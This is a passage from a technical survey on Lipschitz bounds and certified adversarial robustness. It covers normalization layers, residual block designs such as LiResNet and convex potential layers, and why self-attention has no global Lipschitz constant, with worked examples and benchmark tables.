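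A bound on such a network therefore has to account for normalization. Zhang and colleagues derive an estimate for transformers that multiplies one term per block,

1 + √p · max‖W_V‖₂ · ‖W_O‖₂ + ‖W_up‖₂ · ‖W_down‖₂,

where p is the number of heads. They leave out the normalization factor from their own table because they regard the linear layers as the main source of amplification. The rescaling above brings every term closer to 1 without changing the scores, and a smaller factor than 0.01 would bring it closer still. The estimate is thus not a valid Lipschitz bound for a network with layer normalization, and dividing a margin by it could certify a radius that is too large. Zhang and colleagues use it to rank four architectures, with the vision transformer ViT-B-16 as the most robust, and describe the ranking as a theoretical trend. They measure the sensitivity of trained networks separately.

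With ε above zero, the cancellation is only approximate, and it fails once the spread is close to √ε. At ε = 0.00001, the token (1, 3) still becomes almost exactly (−1, 1), but (0.001, 0.003) becomes about (−0.30, 0.30). Shrinking the weights therefore reduces the output only after the spread has fallen to a few thousandths.

### RMSNorm

Many recent language models use *RMSNorm*, which skips the centring. It divides each token by its root mean square q, the square root of the average squared entry, again with ε added under the root. The derivation of the Jacobian is the same, with u in place of z, the identity matrix in place of M, and q in place of σ.

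| | Layer normalization | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Output | γ ⊙ (u − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β | γ ⊙ u/√(q² + ε) |
| Jacobian norm at u | at most g/√(σ² + ε) | at most g/√(q² + ε) |
| Tokens where it breaks down if ε = 0 | all entries equal | all entries zero |
| Global bound if ε > 0 | g/√ε | g/√ε |
| Effect of multiplying u by a positive number, if ε = 0 | none | none |

RMSNorm has the same global bound, but its sensitivity comes close to that bound at far fewer tokens. Layer normalization is sensitive near every vector whose entries are all equal, however large its norm, while RMSNorm is sensitive only near the zero vector. The tokens (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001) have a root mean square of about 1, so RMSNorm leaves the distance between them almost unchanged.

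RMSNorm stretches the difference between the tokens (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) by a factor of about 1,414 without ε, and by about 309 with ε = 0.00001. Because q² = σ² + μ², the root mean square q is never smaller than the standard deviation σ. So for the same token, γ and ε, the limit on RMSNorm's Jacobian norm never exceeds layer normalization's.

### Local bounds and measured norms

If every token that reaches a normalization has a reasonable spread, a much smaller local bound holds. Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025), in *ModHiFi*, prove one as part of a method for removing components from trained networks. Let x and y be two centred tokens with lengths a and b, both at least r, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Then

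‖x − y‖² = a² + b² − 2abc ≥ 2ab(1 − c) = ab · ‖x/a − y/b‖² ≥ r² · ‖x/a − y/b‖².

Dividing each vector by its length therefore has Lipschitz constant at most 1/r, and after multiplying by γ the bound becomes g/r. The same argument applies to RMSNorm if x and y are the uncentred tokens.

Kashyap and colleagues write the normalization as a division by the length ‖z‖. Standard layers divide by σ, which is smaller than ‖z‖ by a factor of √d, so their bound is √d · g/r. In the two-entry example, r is about 0.0007 and the bound is exactly 2,000. To include ε, we can append the constant √(dε) to both centred vectors as an extra entry. This leaves the distance between them unchanged, and the same proof then gives

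L = g/√(r²/d + ε).

For the two tokens in the example, this is about 312, again equal to the actual stretch.

Kashyap and colleagues measured how small r is in practice. They ran 100 samples from Alpaca, an instruction dataset, through several trained models and recorded the smallest input norm at each normalization layer. The minimum ranged from 0.2 to 60, depending on the model and layer, and tended to increase with depth. They conclude that well-trained transformers are Lipschitz continuous, contrary to earlier literature, but their analysis covers only the feedforward parts and leaves attention for later work.

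In their formula, a minimum of 0.2 means that 1/r is at most 5. A standard layer has the additional factor √d. For tokens with 768 entries and γ = 1, ignoring ε, the bound is about 139 at a norm of 0.2 and about 0.46 at a norm of 60. So normalization shrinks changes at the layers with the largest norms, but at the layers with the smallest norms the local bound is not much better than the global one.

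These measurements don't prove a bound. A certificate must cover every input within its radius, including inputs that an attacker chooses because they produce a small spread, and these may produce smaller norms than any of the 100 ordinary samples. Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum isn't guaranteed for all inputs, but their theorem assumes that it holds. For layer normalization, r must also be the length after centring. Centring never makes a vector longer, so a norm measured before centring may overstate r.

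We can sometimes prove a lower bound r on the length of the centred token. If that length is 60 and the input to the layer moves by at most 1, the length remains at least 59, so we can take r = 59. For the first normalization in a network, the limit on movement follows directly from the size of the allowed input change. For later ones, we need a bound on how far the residual stream has moved, which depends on the Lipschitz bounds of all the earlier layers. Once that bound reaches the length of the centred token, this argument no longer gives a positive r, and only the global bound g/√ε remains.

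The same choice arises in generalization theory. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies when adding a block to a trained network lowers its error on new data. The proof needs normalization to have a finite Lipschitz constant. To get one, they either assume a minimum norm that holds across all inputs, weights and layers, which they call an idealized condition, or rely on ε and accept constants that depend on it.

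### Removing the division

The more direct repair is to keep the centring and drop the division. Centring is an orthogonal projection, so it never lengthens a vector. *CenterNorm*, the replacement for layer normalization in a transformer design called LipsFormer, is

γ ⊙ (d/(d − 1)) · (u − μ) + β.

Its Lipschitz constant is d/(d − 1) when γ = 1, or about 1.0013 for tokens with 768 entries, and at most g times this value in general. It is a fixed linear map, so premises 1 and 2 hold. The product bound for 24 of these layers is about 1.03, compared with 10⁶⁰ for layer normalization.

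The tradeoff is that CenterNorm does not limit the size of the network's activations. With β = 0, the output of layer normalization is never longer than √d · g, but doubling a token doubles the output of CenterNorm. Large tokens therefore stay large when they enter self-attention, where the Lipschitz bound depends on the size of the input.

Setting ε = 1 and γ = 1 keeps some of the division and makes layer normalization 1-Lipschitz, but the layer then does little more than centre tokens whose spread is well below 1. Sakai and Imaizumi's simplified transformer instead caps token length by dividing by a number that is never below 1, which limits the size of a token without amplifying small differences.

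*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers and tested how much dividing by the standard deviation matters. The verifier computes upper and lower limits on every quantity in the network as one word's vector moves within a ball. For the variance, it needs a lower limit on each squared difference (uᵢ − μ)². That limit is zero if uᵢ − μ might be either positive or negative within the ball. With enough such entries, the lower limit on the standard deviation becomes very small, and dividing by it makes the limits on the output very wide.

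They therefore trained small sentiment classifiers with a version of layer normalization that centres each token but doesn't divide it by its standard deviation. The table compares these with standard models on Yelp reviews and on SST, a collection of sentences labelled as positive or negative. The certified radii are averages over the word positions in 10 correctly classified test sentences. The percentages give each radius as a share of the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the prediction. That distance is an upper limit on any valid radius.

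| Dataset and depth | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, centring only | Certified radius, standard | Certified radius, centring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 91.7% | 91.5% | 0.019 (0.13%) | 0.483 (48%) |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 92.0% | 91.5% | 0.002 (0.016%) | 0.149 (14%) |
| SST, 1 layer | 83.0% | 83.2% | 0.013 (0.082%) | 0.454 (69%) |
| SST, 2 layers | 82.5% | 83.5% | 0.003 (0.017%) | 0.315 (50%) |

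The percentages allow a fairer comparison than the radii because each model learns its own word vectors, at its own scale. The nearest word that changes the prediction is on average about 15 away in the standard models and about 0.6 to 1.1 away in the models that only centre. Removing the division increases the certified radius, as a share of this distance, by a factor of several hundred or more and changes accuracy by at most one percentage point.

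Most of this improvement probably comes from the verifier's tighter limits, not from greater robustness. The standard models may have been far more robust than their certificates showed. Removing the division also does not solve the problem of depth. On Yelp, a second layer still reduces the certified share from 48% to 14%.

The accuracy figures are also weak evidence about large models. Shi and colleagues trained these networks from scratch with one or two layers and token vectors of 256 entries. Models without any normalization did about as well, at 91.4% and 91.5% on Yelp and 83.0% and 83.5% on SST. Networks this shallow hardly needed normalization, so the 2020 experiment can't show whether a deep transformer would train equally well without the division.

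## Residual connections: a valid bound that grows with depth

Premise 3 of the feedforward proof assumes that the network only composes its layers, but a residual connection also adds a block's input x to its output f(x). The sum x + f(x) still has a Lipschitz bound, so residual connections weaken the premise without breaking it. However, this bound is larger than the Lipschitz constant of f alone, and the gap grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

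### The 1 + L bound

Let the branch f have Lipschitz constant L. By the triangle inequality,

‖x + f(x) − x′ − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖x − x′‖.

The block as a whole therefore has the bound 1 + L. The blocks follow one another in sequence, so we can multiply their bounds as before:

(1 + L₁) · (1 + L₂) · … · (1 + Lₘ).

A transformer with 12 blocks has 24 branches. If every branch is 1-Lipschitz, the bound is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. Without the residual connections, 24 such layers in a row would have a bound of 1. The table gives the bound for several branch constants, and the radius it certifies if the rest of the network is 1-Lipschitz and the margin is 10.

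| Constant of each branch | Bound for 24 branches | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 million | 0.0000004 |
| 0.5 | 16,834 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.72 |
| 1/24 | 2.7 | 2.65 |

To see where the 16.8 million comes from, suppose the branches are linear, with matrices A₁ to A₂₄. The network is then the product (I + A₂₄) … (I + A₁), where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this out gives 2²⁴ terms, one for each set of branches the signal can pass through. Each term has norm at most 1, and the bound adds these norms as if all the terms pointed in the same direction.

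Residual connections increase the bound most, in relative terms, when the branches have small Lipschitz constants. In the earlier example of 24 normalizations with a bound of 316 each, they raise each factor from 316 to 317, which increases the product by only about 8%. But when the branches are 1-Lipschitz, the residual connections account for the entire bound of 16.8 million.

### The direction of the branch's output

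The bound is exact for some branches and loose for others. The branches f(x) = x and f(x) = −x both have constant 1, so the bound for the block is 2 in either case. With f(x) = x, the block doubles its input, and 24 such blocks stretch every change by a factor of 2²⁴. With f(x) = −x, the block outputs zero for every input, so its true constant is 0.

Let a be a change in the input and c the resulting change in the branch's output. The block's output changes by a + c, and

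‖a + c‖² = ‖a‖² + 2 a·c + ‖c‖².

The branch's Lipschitz constant limits the length of c. The middle term depends on the angle between a and c, which spectral norms don't measure. In a transformer, reversing the sign of W_down and b_down turns the feedforward branch f into −f but leaves every spectral norm unchanged. Any bound computed only from the norms is therefore the same for both networks, and to be valid it must be at least as large as the larger of their two Lipschitz constants.

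Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that the bound is usually loose because it is tight only when the branch's output points in the same direction as its input. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other. If a and c are at right angles and equal in length, the block stretches the change by √2 instead of 2, and 24 blocks stretch it by 4,096 instead of 16.8 million.

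A certificate can't use the smaller figure, though, because an attacker chooses the direction of the change and needs only one in which the branch reinforces the input. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, note that 1 + L is difficult to improve on for a general branch, and that stronger results need assumptions about the branch's form. The repairs below either change how the block combines x and f(x) or restrict f so that the angle is known.

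### Averaging instead of adding

The simplest repair replaces the sum with a weighted average,

(1 − α) x + α f(x), with α between 0 and 1.

By the triangle inequality, a residual block that computes (1 − α)x + αf(x), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, has a Lipschitz constant of at most (1 − α) + αL, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the branch f. If the branch is 1-Lipschitz, this bound is at most 1, so a stack of these blocks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at any depth. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that a weighted average of 1-Lipschitz maps is 1-Lipschitz.

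Designers use weighted residual connections in transformers and other networks. Brau and colleagues list them among the changes in LipsFormer, the transformer design that also introduced CenterNorm. The ImageNet network in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) learns how to mix the two paths while keeping each block 1-Lipschitz.

Lowering the bound to 1 does not by itself increase the certified radius, because averaging also shrinks the scores. With α = 1/2, each block computes half of x + f(x). If the branches are ReLU networks and neither they nor the final layer have biases, halving the input to a branch or the final layer halves its output. After 24 blocks, the scores and the margin are then 2²⁴ times smaller than in the ordinary network. The bound is also 2²⁴ times smaller, so every certified radius is unchanged.

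The real gain comes from giving the branch a small weight. We can rewrite the average as

(1 − α) · (x + α/(1 − α) · f(x)),

which is an ordinary residual block with a weaker branch, followed by an overall scaling. For α = 1/24, the branch's weight relative to x is 1/23. The product bound for 24 ordinary blocks with this weight is about 2.8, compared with 16.8 million at full weight. But each branch can now change the signal only slightly, so training has to produce large margins out of many small steps.

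### Linear residual blocks

Hu and colleagues keep the sum but make the branch linear. Their block computes x + Wx, where W is a convolution. Since

x + Wx = (I + W)x,

the block is a single linear map, and its exact Lipschitz constant is ‖I + W‖₂. This norm does take account of direction: it is 2 for W = I and 0 for W = −I. For W = diag(0.5, −1), the triangle inequality gives 2, but the true constant is 1.5.

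For a convolution, adding the identity means adding 1 to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration can then estimate the norm of the combined convolution. The network, called *LiResNet*, applies an activation after each block, so the residual connection does not bypass the activation, unlike in an ordinary block. The product bound may still be loose across blocks, as in any feedforward network.

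A plain convolutional network can represent every function that LiResNet can, since I + W is itself a convolution. Hu and colleagues argue that the two train differently, because writing the layer as x + Wx helps gradients pass through many layers. Their experiments support this.

The table shows certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255, or about 0.141, for three architectures trained with the same method. This method computes the product bound during training and penalizes the network when another class could score higher than the correct one within the target radius.

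| Dataset and number of blocks | Plain convolutional | Ordinary residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 18 | training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 6 | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 12 | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 18 | training failed | 33.6% | 38.0% |

LiResNet gained 5.2 to 6.5 percentage points over ordinary residual blocks on CIFAR-10, and 3.7 to 4.4 points on CIFAR-100. Ordinary residual networks could be trained at 18 blocks but gained almost nothing from the extra depth. At six blocks, they did worse than plain convolutional networks. We would expect this if the 1 + L bound is loose, because training then has to suppress the branches more than robustness requires.

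Some of LiResNet's overall performance comes from a new loss function. Earlier training of this kind penalized only the strongest rival class at each step. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, that rival changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of the training images during the first 100 passes. The new loss penalizes all rivals at once. It raised LiResNet's certified robust accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, but only from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10. All three architectures in the table used it, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

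A wider LiResNet reached 66.9% on CIFAR-10, or 70.1% with extra training images from a generative model. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues obtained 35.0% certified robust accuracy and 45.6% ordinary accuracy, and they believe this was the first deterministic result on that dataset. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. Randomized smoothing had higher certified accuracy at the same radius, but without a deterministic guarantee.

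These were the best deterministic results in 2023, but later networks have surpassed them. Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1% for CIFAR-10 at the same radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports higher certified accuracy than earlier networks, including a later version of LiResNet, on nearly every measure it compares.

Linear branches are of limited use in a transformer because both of its branches are nonlinear. When Hu and colleagues tried their block in vision transformers, they found that attention was a bigger obstacle than the residual connection.

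### Gradient steps on a convex function

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, keep a nonlinear branch but ensure that it never reinforces a change in the input. Their *convex potential layer* is

z = x − (2/‖W‖₂²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

Because the same matrix W appears on both sides of the activation, Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) is the gradient of a convex function of x, half the sum of the squared entries of ReLU(Wx + b). The branch has a minus sign, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function. Gradient descent on a convex function never moves two points further apart if the step is small enough, and 2/‖W‖₂² is the largest step for which this is guaranteed here.

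We can check this from the Jacobian, which is

J = I − (2/‖W‖₂²) · WᵀDW,

where D is again the diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that shows which neurons are on. For any vector v, the number vᵀWᵀDWv is the sum of the squared entries of Wv over the neurons that are on. This is at least 0 and at most ‖Wv‖², which is at most ‖W‖₂² ‖v‖². The eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix WᵀDW therefore lie between 0 and ‖W‖₂². If λ is one of them, the corresponding eigenvalue of J is

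1 − 2λ/‖W‖₂²,

which lies between 1 (for λ = 0) and −1 (for λ = ‖W‖₂²). J is symmetric, so its spectral norm is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues and is at most 1.

The argument also covers changes of any size. For any two numbers p and p′, ReLU(p) − ReLU(p′) equals (p − p′) times some factor between 0 and 1. If we put these factors on the diagonal of D, the matrix above exactly relates x − x′ to z − z′. The same eigenvalue calculation then applies, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

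The minus sign is essential, because with a plus sign the eigenvalues would lie between 1 and 3. The 1 + L bound is 3 for either sign, since it uses only the branch's Lipschitz constant, which can be as large as 2, and not the branch's direction.

For a single input with W = 1 and b = 0, a convex potential layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|. It can therefore represent the absolute value up to sign, which an ordinary ReLU network cannot do if every spectral norm is at most 1. Brau and colleagues cite a more general result by Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed set of inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as a multi-class classifier's scores.

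Meunier and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,000 layers this way without normalization. Their largest network in the main experiments certified 64.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.141 and 33.0% at radius 0.424. They point out that the layer may shrink changes to its input, so the true Lipschitz constant of a deep stack may be well below 1, in which case the certified radii are smaller than they could be. They suggest this may be why their networks resisted attacks much better than competing 1-Lipschitz networks with similar certificates.

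A transformer's feedforward branch has the same general shape as a convex potential layer, with two linear maps around an activation. To make it one, a designer would have to remove the normalization and the output bias, fix W_down as a negative multiple of the transpose of W_up, and replace GELU. The proof requires an activation whose slope stays between 0 and 1, and GELU's slope is slightly negative for some inputs. With W = 1 and b = 0, using GELU in place of ReLU makes the layer's slope reach about 1.26 near x = −1.4.

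### A separate step size for each neuron

The convex potential layer uses the same step size for every neuron, based on the direction that W stretches most. Take W = diag(2, 0.1) with no bias. The step size is 2/4 = 0.5. When both neurons are on, the layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (−x₁, 0.995x₂), so the second neuron has almost no effect.

Araujo and colleagues remove this restriction with *SDP-based Lipschitz layers* (SLL). In the notation used above, the layer is

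z = x − 2 WᵀT⁻¹ ReLU(Wx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, one per neuron. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. Setting every entry of T to ‖W‖₂² satisfies this condition and gives the convex potential layer. In the example, T = diag(4, 0.01) also satisfies it, and the layer then maps (x₁, x₂) to (−x₁, −x₂) when both neurons are on.

The proof uses the same ReLU inequality as LipSDP. Let a be the change in x, p = Wa the change in the neurons' inputs, and c the change in their outputs. Then

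‖a − 2WᵀT⁻¹c‖² = ‖a‖² − 4 pᵀT⁻¹c + 4 cᵀT⁻¹WWᵀT⁻¹c.

The condition on T means that replacing WWᵀ by T can only make the last term larger. That term becomes 4cᵀT⁻¹c, and the right-hand side is at most

‖a‖² − 4 · Σᵢ cᵢ(pᵢ − cᵢ)/Tᵢᵢ.

Each product cᵢ(pᵢ − cᵢ) is at least 0 for ReLU, so the result is at most ‖a‖².

LipSDP has to solve an optimization problem to find its weights, but SLL computes T from a formula:

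Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ,

where the qᵢ are positive numbers that the network learns along with W. With every qᵢ equal to 1, each diagonal entry of T − WWᵀ is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. By the Gershgorin circle theorem, a symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues. Araujo and colleagues show that the formula works for any positive qᵢ.

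The evidence that SLL improves on the convex potential layer is less clear than the theory. In October 2023, Araujo and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that an implementation error had made the originally published accuracies incorrect. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) retrained the small and medium versions of SLL in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*. The medium network certified 63.7% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.141, and 64.6% with a tighter choice of T based on Gram iteration. Meunier and colleagues had reported 63.3% for a convex potential network with the same number of layers. At radius 0.424 the gap was larger, with 46.4% for SLL and 32.5% for the convex potential network, although the two papers used different training settings.

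Hu and colleagues also replaced the linear residual blocks in their 12-block design with SLL layers. The resulting network had a certified robust accuracy of 59.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.9% for LiResNet. They suggest that the strong published results for the largest SLL network come mainly from its 236 million parameters.

### Growth exponents and numerical overflow

Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, also certify residual networks, but against *overflow*, a different failure that occurs when a number inside the network becomes too large for the computer's number format. Their method applies before training and gives a depth up to which neither the activations nor the gradients can overflow.

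They write each block as x + Δt · v(x), where Δt is a fixed step size, and describe the branch v by two exponents. The *growth exponent* q limits the size of the branch's output:

‖v(x)‖ ≤ c‖x‖^q + b.

The *sensitivity exponent* bounds how fast the norm of the branch's Jacobian grows with ‖x‖. An exponent of 0 means the branch has a finite global Lipschitz constant, and an exponent of 2 means the Jacobian's norm may grow as fast as ‖x‖².

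The growth exponent q determines how quickly the residual stream can grow with depth. If q is below 1, the limit on the stream's length grows like a power of the depth. If q is 1, the limit grows exponentially, by a factor of 1 + cΔt per block. If q is above 1, the logarithm of the limit grows exponentially. For example, a block that computes x + x doubles its input, so a stream that starts at 1 stays below the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, for 127 blocks. With blocks that compute x + x², a stream that starts at 2 exceeds this number at the seventh block.

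To bound the gradients, Gu and colleagues take K, the largest Jacobian norm the branch can have on the region the stream can reach. The gradient then grows by a factor of at most 1 + KΔt per block, which is the 1 + L bound with L = KΔt. The certified depth is the largest depth at which the bounds on the stream and the gradients both stay below the largest representable number.

The exponents help predict which architectures will train. A branch that starts with layer normalization can have both exponents equal to 0 if ε is positive. Self-attention without normalization has growth exponent 1 and sensitivity exponent 2. In an experiment with GPT-2, training diverged without normalization. Normalizing the inputs to the queries and keys, which lowers the sensitivity exponent to 1, made training stable. In some forecasting tasks, stable networks with growth exponent 1 did better than normalized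 ones with exponent 0.

None of this limits how easily an attacker can change a prediction. The exponents don't depend on the constants in front of them, so layer normalization has a sensitivity exponent of 0 even when its global Lipschitz bound is 316. A robustness certificate also tolerates far less amplification. Twenty-four blocks that each double a change can amplify it by a factor of 16.8 million without coming near overflow in 32-bit arithmetic, but certifying a radius of 0.1 for an input with margin 10 requires a Lipschitz bound below about 71.

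## Self-attention has no global bound

Self-attention violates premises 1 and 4 of the feedforward proof because its weights depend on the input and no finite constant limits how fast its output can change. Layer normalization has a global bound because of its constant ε, but dot-product attention has no term that does the same.

### Three tokens on a line

Consider one head and three scalar tokens, −s, 0 and s. All projection weights equal 1, so every token is its own query, key and value. The middle token is 0, so its score with every token is 0. The softmax therefore gives each token an attention weight of 1/3, and the middle token's output is the mean of the values, 0.

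Now move the middle token from 0 to a small number t:

- Its scores become −st, t² and st.
- The softmax changes its weights by about −st/3, 0 and st/3.
- Multiplying these changes by the values −s, 0 and s adds 2s²t/3 to the output.
- The middle token's own value has risen by t, which adds t/3.

The derivative of the middle token's output with respect to that token is therefore

(1 + 2s²)/3,

which is 67 at s = 10 and 6,667 at s = 100. Larger steps have a similar effect. At s = 10, moving the token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8.

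Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that if all the weight matrices are nonzero, dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. This holds for any number of heads and in any of the usual p-norms, including the Euclidean one. The proof uses a token's Jacobian, which contains the variance of all the tokens under that token's attention weights. If the token is zero, its weights are equal wherever the other tokens are, so spreading the others out makes the variance arbitrarily large. The result still holds when biases are added to the queries and keys.

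### The softmax is not the cause

The softmax itself is well behaved. If its output is the vector of weights w, its Jacobian is diag(w) − wwᵀ. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, show that the spectral norm of this matrix is at most

w₁(1 − w₁ + w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the largest and second-largest weights. Since w₂ is at most 1 − w₁, the norm is at most 2w₁(1 − w₁), which never exceeds 1/2. Two equal weights of 1/2 reach this limit, so the softmax has Lipschitz constant exactly 1/2. Luo and colleagues prove the same value and correct an earlier published value of 1.

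An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so its slope with respect to the query is the key, which can be arbitrarily large. In the example, the keys contribute one factor of s to the derivative, and the values contribute the other. If we removed the softmax and used the raw scores as weights, the derivative would be 2s², about three times larger. If we kept the weights fixed at 1/3, it would be 1/3.

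A repair must therefore limit the slope of the scores and also prevent large values from amplifying a small change in the weights, because the weights multiply the values.

### Bounds for tokens of limited length

Attention does have a finite bound if no token is longer than some R. Let A = W_Q W_Kᵀ/√dₕ, the matrix that turns a pair of tokens into a score, and let P be the n × n matrix of attention weights. A change in the input can affect the output in three ways:

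- Through the values, it can grow by a factor of at most ‖P‖₂, which is at most √n. This worst case occurs when all n tokens put their full weight on the same token, because moving that token then moves every output.
- Through the queries, each token alters only its own weights. This contributes at most R²‖A‖₂.
- Through the keys, one token can alter the weights of all the others. This contributes at most √n · R²‖A‖₂.

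Adding these terms, rounding up slightly and multiplying by the norm of W_V gives a bound that Yudin and colleagues published:

L = √n · (1 + 2R²‖A‖₂) · ‖W_V‖₂.

It improves by a constant factor on an earlier bound from Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*:

L = √3 · ‖W_V‖₂ · √(‖A‖₂² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

Both bounds grow with the square of the maximum token norm and the square root of the sequence length. For three tokens of norm at most 10 and weights of 1, the bounds are 348 and 625. The Jacobian norm at the input (−10, 0, 10) is about 67.

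A certificate can use such a bound only if the changed input stays inside the region where the bound holds. Suppose the longest of the three tokens has length 9, the margin is 10 and the rest of the network is 1-Lipschitz. With R = 10, the certified radius is 10 / (1.414 × 348), or about 0.02. A change that small can't make any token longer than 10, so the certificate is valid. If the formula gave a radius above 1, we would have to cap it at 1 or recompute the bound with a larger R.

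The Lipschitz constant can indeed grow with √n. Castin and colleagues construct inputs with one token at one point and all the others at a second point, chosen so that the others attend to the lone token. When W_V is the identity, the Lipschitz constant is then at least √(n − 1)/2, as long as n is below a limit that grows exponentially with R². For the language models BERT and GPT-2, this limit is far above any practical sequence length. If all n tokens are identical, however, the Jacobian norm is 1 for any n.

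The growth with R² also occurs, but only at unusual inputs. For almost every arrangement of tokens, scaling them all up eventually makes each token put nearly all its attention weight on a single token. The Jacobian norm is then at most about √n · ‖W_V‖₂, however large the token vectors are. In the three-token example with s = 10, moving the middle token from 0 to 1 reduces its derivative from 67 to 0.009. But an attacker who can change the input by 1 can move the token back to 0, so a certificate of radius 1 has to use the larger derivative.

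There is also a bound that doesn't depend on sequence length at all,

L = ‖W_V‖₂ · (1 + 3R²‖A‖₂) · exp(2R²‖A‖₂),

but the exponential makes it useless in practice. With R²‖A‖₂ = 10 and ‖W_V‖₂ = 1, it is about 15 billion, so the √n bound is smaller for any sequence of fewer than about 10¹⁷ tokens.

Castin and colleagues also measured Jacobian norms on real text of up to 100 tokens. In BERT and in a randomly initialized GPT-2, the norm grew roughly like n^(1/4), more slowly than the worst-case rate of √n. Inputs built to be difficult reached the √n rate. In the trained GPT-2, growth could be faster than √n because the magnitude of the token vectors entering attention also changed with the number of tokens. Masked attention, in which each token sees only earlier ones, has bounds of the same order.

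### A bound that uses the attention weights

The bounds above allow for the worst possible attention weights. Yudin and colleagues replace this worst case with the weights at a particular input X:

‖J(X)‖₂ ≤ ‖W_V‖₂ · (‖P‖₂ + 2‖X‖₂² ‖A‖₂ · maxᵢ ‖diag(Pᵢ) − PᵢᵀPᵢ‖₂),

where Pᵢ is row i of P, the weights of token i. The last factor is the largest softmax Jacobian norm among the tokens. It is 1/2 for a token that splits its attention equally between two others, but at most 0.02 for one that puts 99% of its weight on a single token. It is also small for a token that spreads its weight evenly over many: with 196 tokens, it is about 0.005.

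At the input (−10, 0, 10), the bound is about 134, twice the true norm of 67. Changing the middle token from 0 to 1 lowers the bound to about 1.5 and the true norm to about 1.4.

This sharp fall also shows why the bound is hard to use in a certificate. The bound applies at one input, and the attention weights may be quite different a short distance away. Yudin and colleagues note that the continuity of the softmax implies a bound on a neighbourhood, but a program still has to find an upper limit on all the weights that can occur there. Finding the exact worst case is computationally hard even for a single head.

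On ordinary inputs, the bound is much tighter than earlier ones. Yudin and colleagues compared them using ViT-L, a large vision transformer, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each divided into 196 patches. Their estimate of the softmax Jacobian norm was off by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for an earlier formula. In the worst case, however, their bound can grow in proportion to n instead of √n, because ‖X‖₂² may grow with n.

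They also used the bound in training, adding a penalty on the softmax term that pushes attention towards either very concentrated or very even weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8%. Accuracy under a standard attack that could change each pixel by up to 2/255 rose from 27.5% to 32.6%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, it rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%. The penalty also considerably reduced the measured Jacobian norms of the whole network, but the accuracies under attack don't certify robustness.

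### How normalization and attention interact

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, argue that assuming bounded inputs is not a significant limitation in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. Kim and colleagues raise two difficulties with this assumption: a finite constant can still be too large to be useful, and each attention layer receives inputs from a different bounded set, which depends on the weights of all the layers before it.

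Layer normalization removes the second difficulty. With β = 0, its output has Euclidean norm at most √d · g, where g is again the largest absolute value in γ. So R = √d · g at every attention layer, regardless of the earlier layers. For d = 768 and g = 1, R is about 27.7.

A complete attention branch, with normalization followed by attention, therefore does have a global Lipschitz bound as long as ε is positive. For one head, it is

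(g/√ε) · √n · (1 + 2d g²‖A‖₂) · ‖W_V‖₂.

For 196 tokens with 768 entries each, queries with 64 entries, g = 1, and W_Q, W_K and W_V with spectral norm 1, ‖A‖₂ is at most 1/8 and the attention factor is at most 14 × 193 = 2,702. With ε = 0.00001, normalization multiplies this by 316, so the branch's bound is about 854,000. The product bound for twelve such branches is about 10⁷¹, even without the feedforward parts.

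The table shows which of the two operations contributes more. Except where stated, it uses the same dimensions and weights.

| Case | Normalization factor | Attention factor |
|---|---|---|
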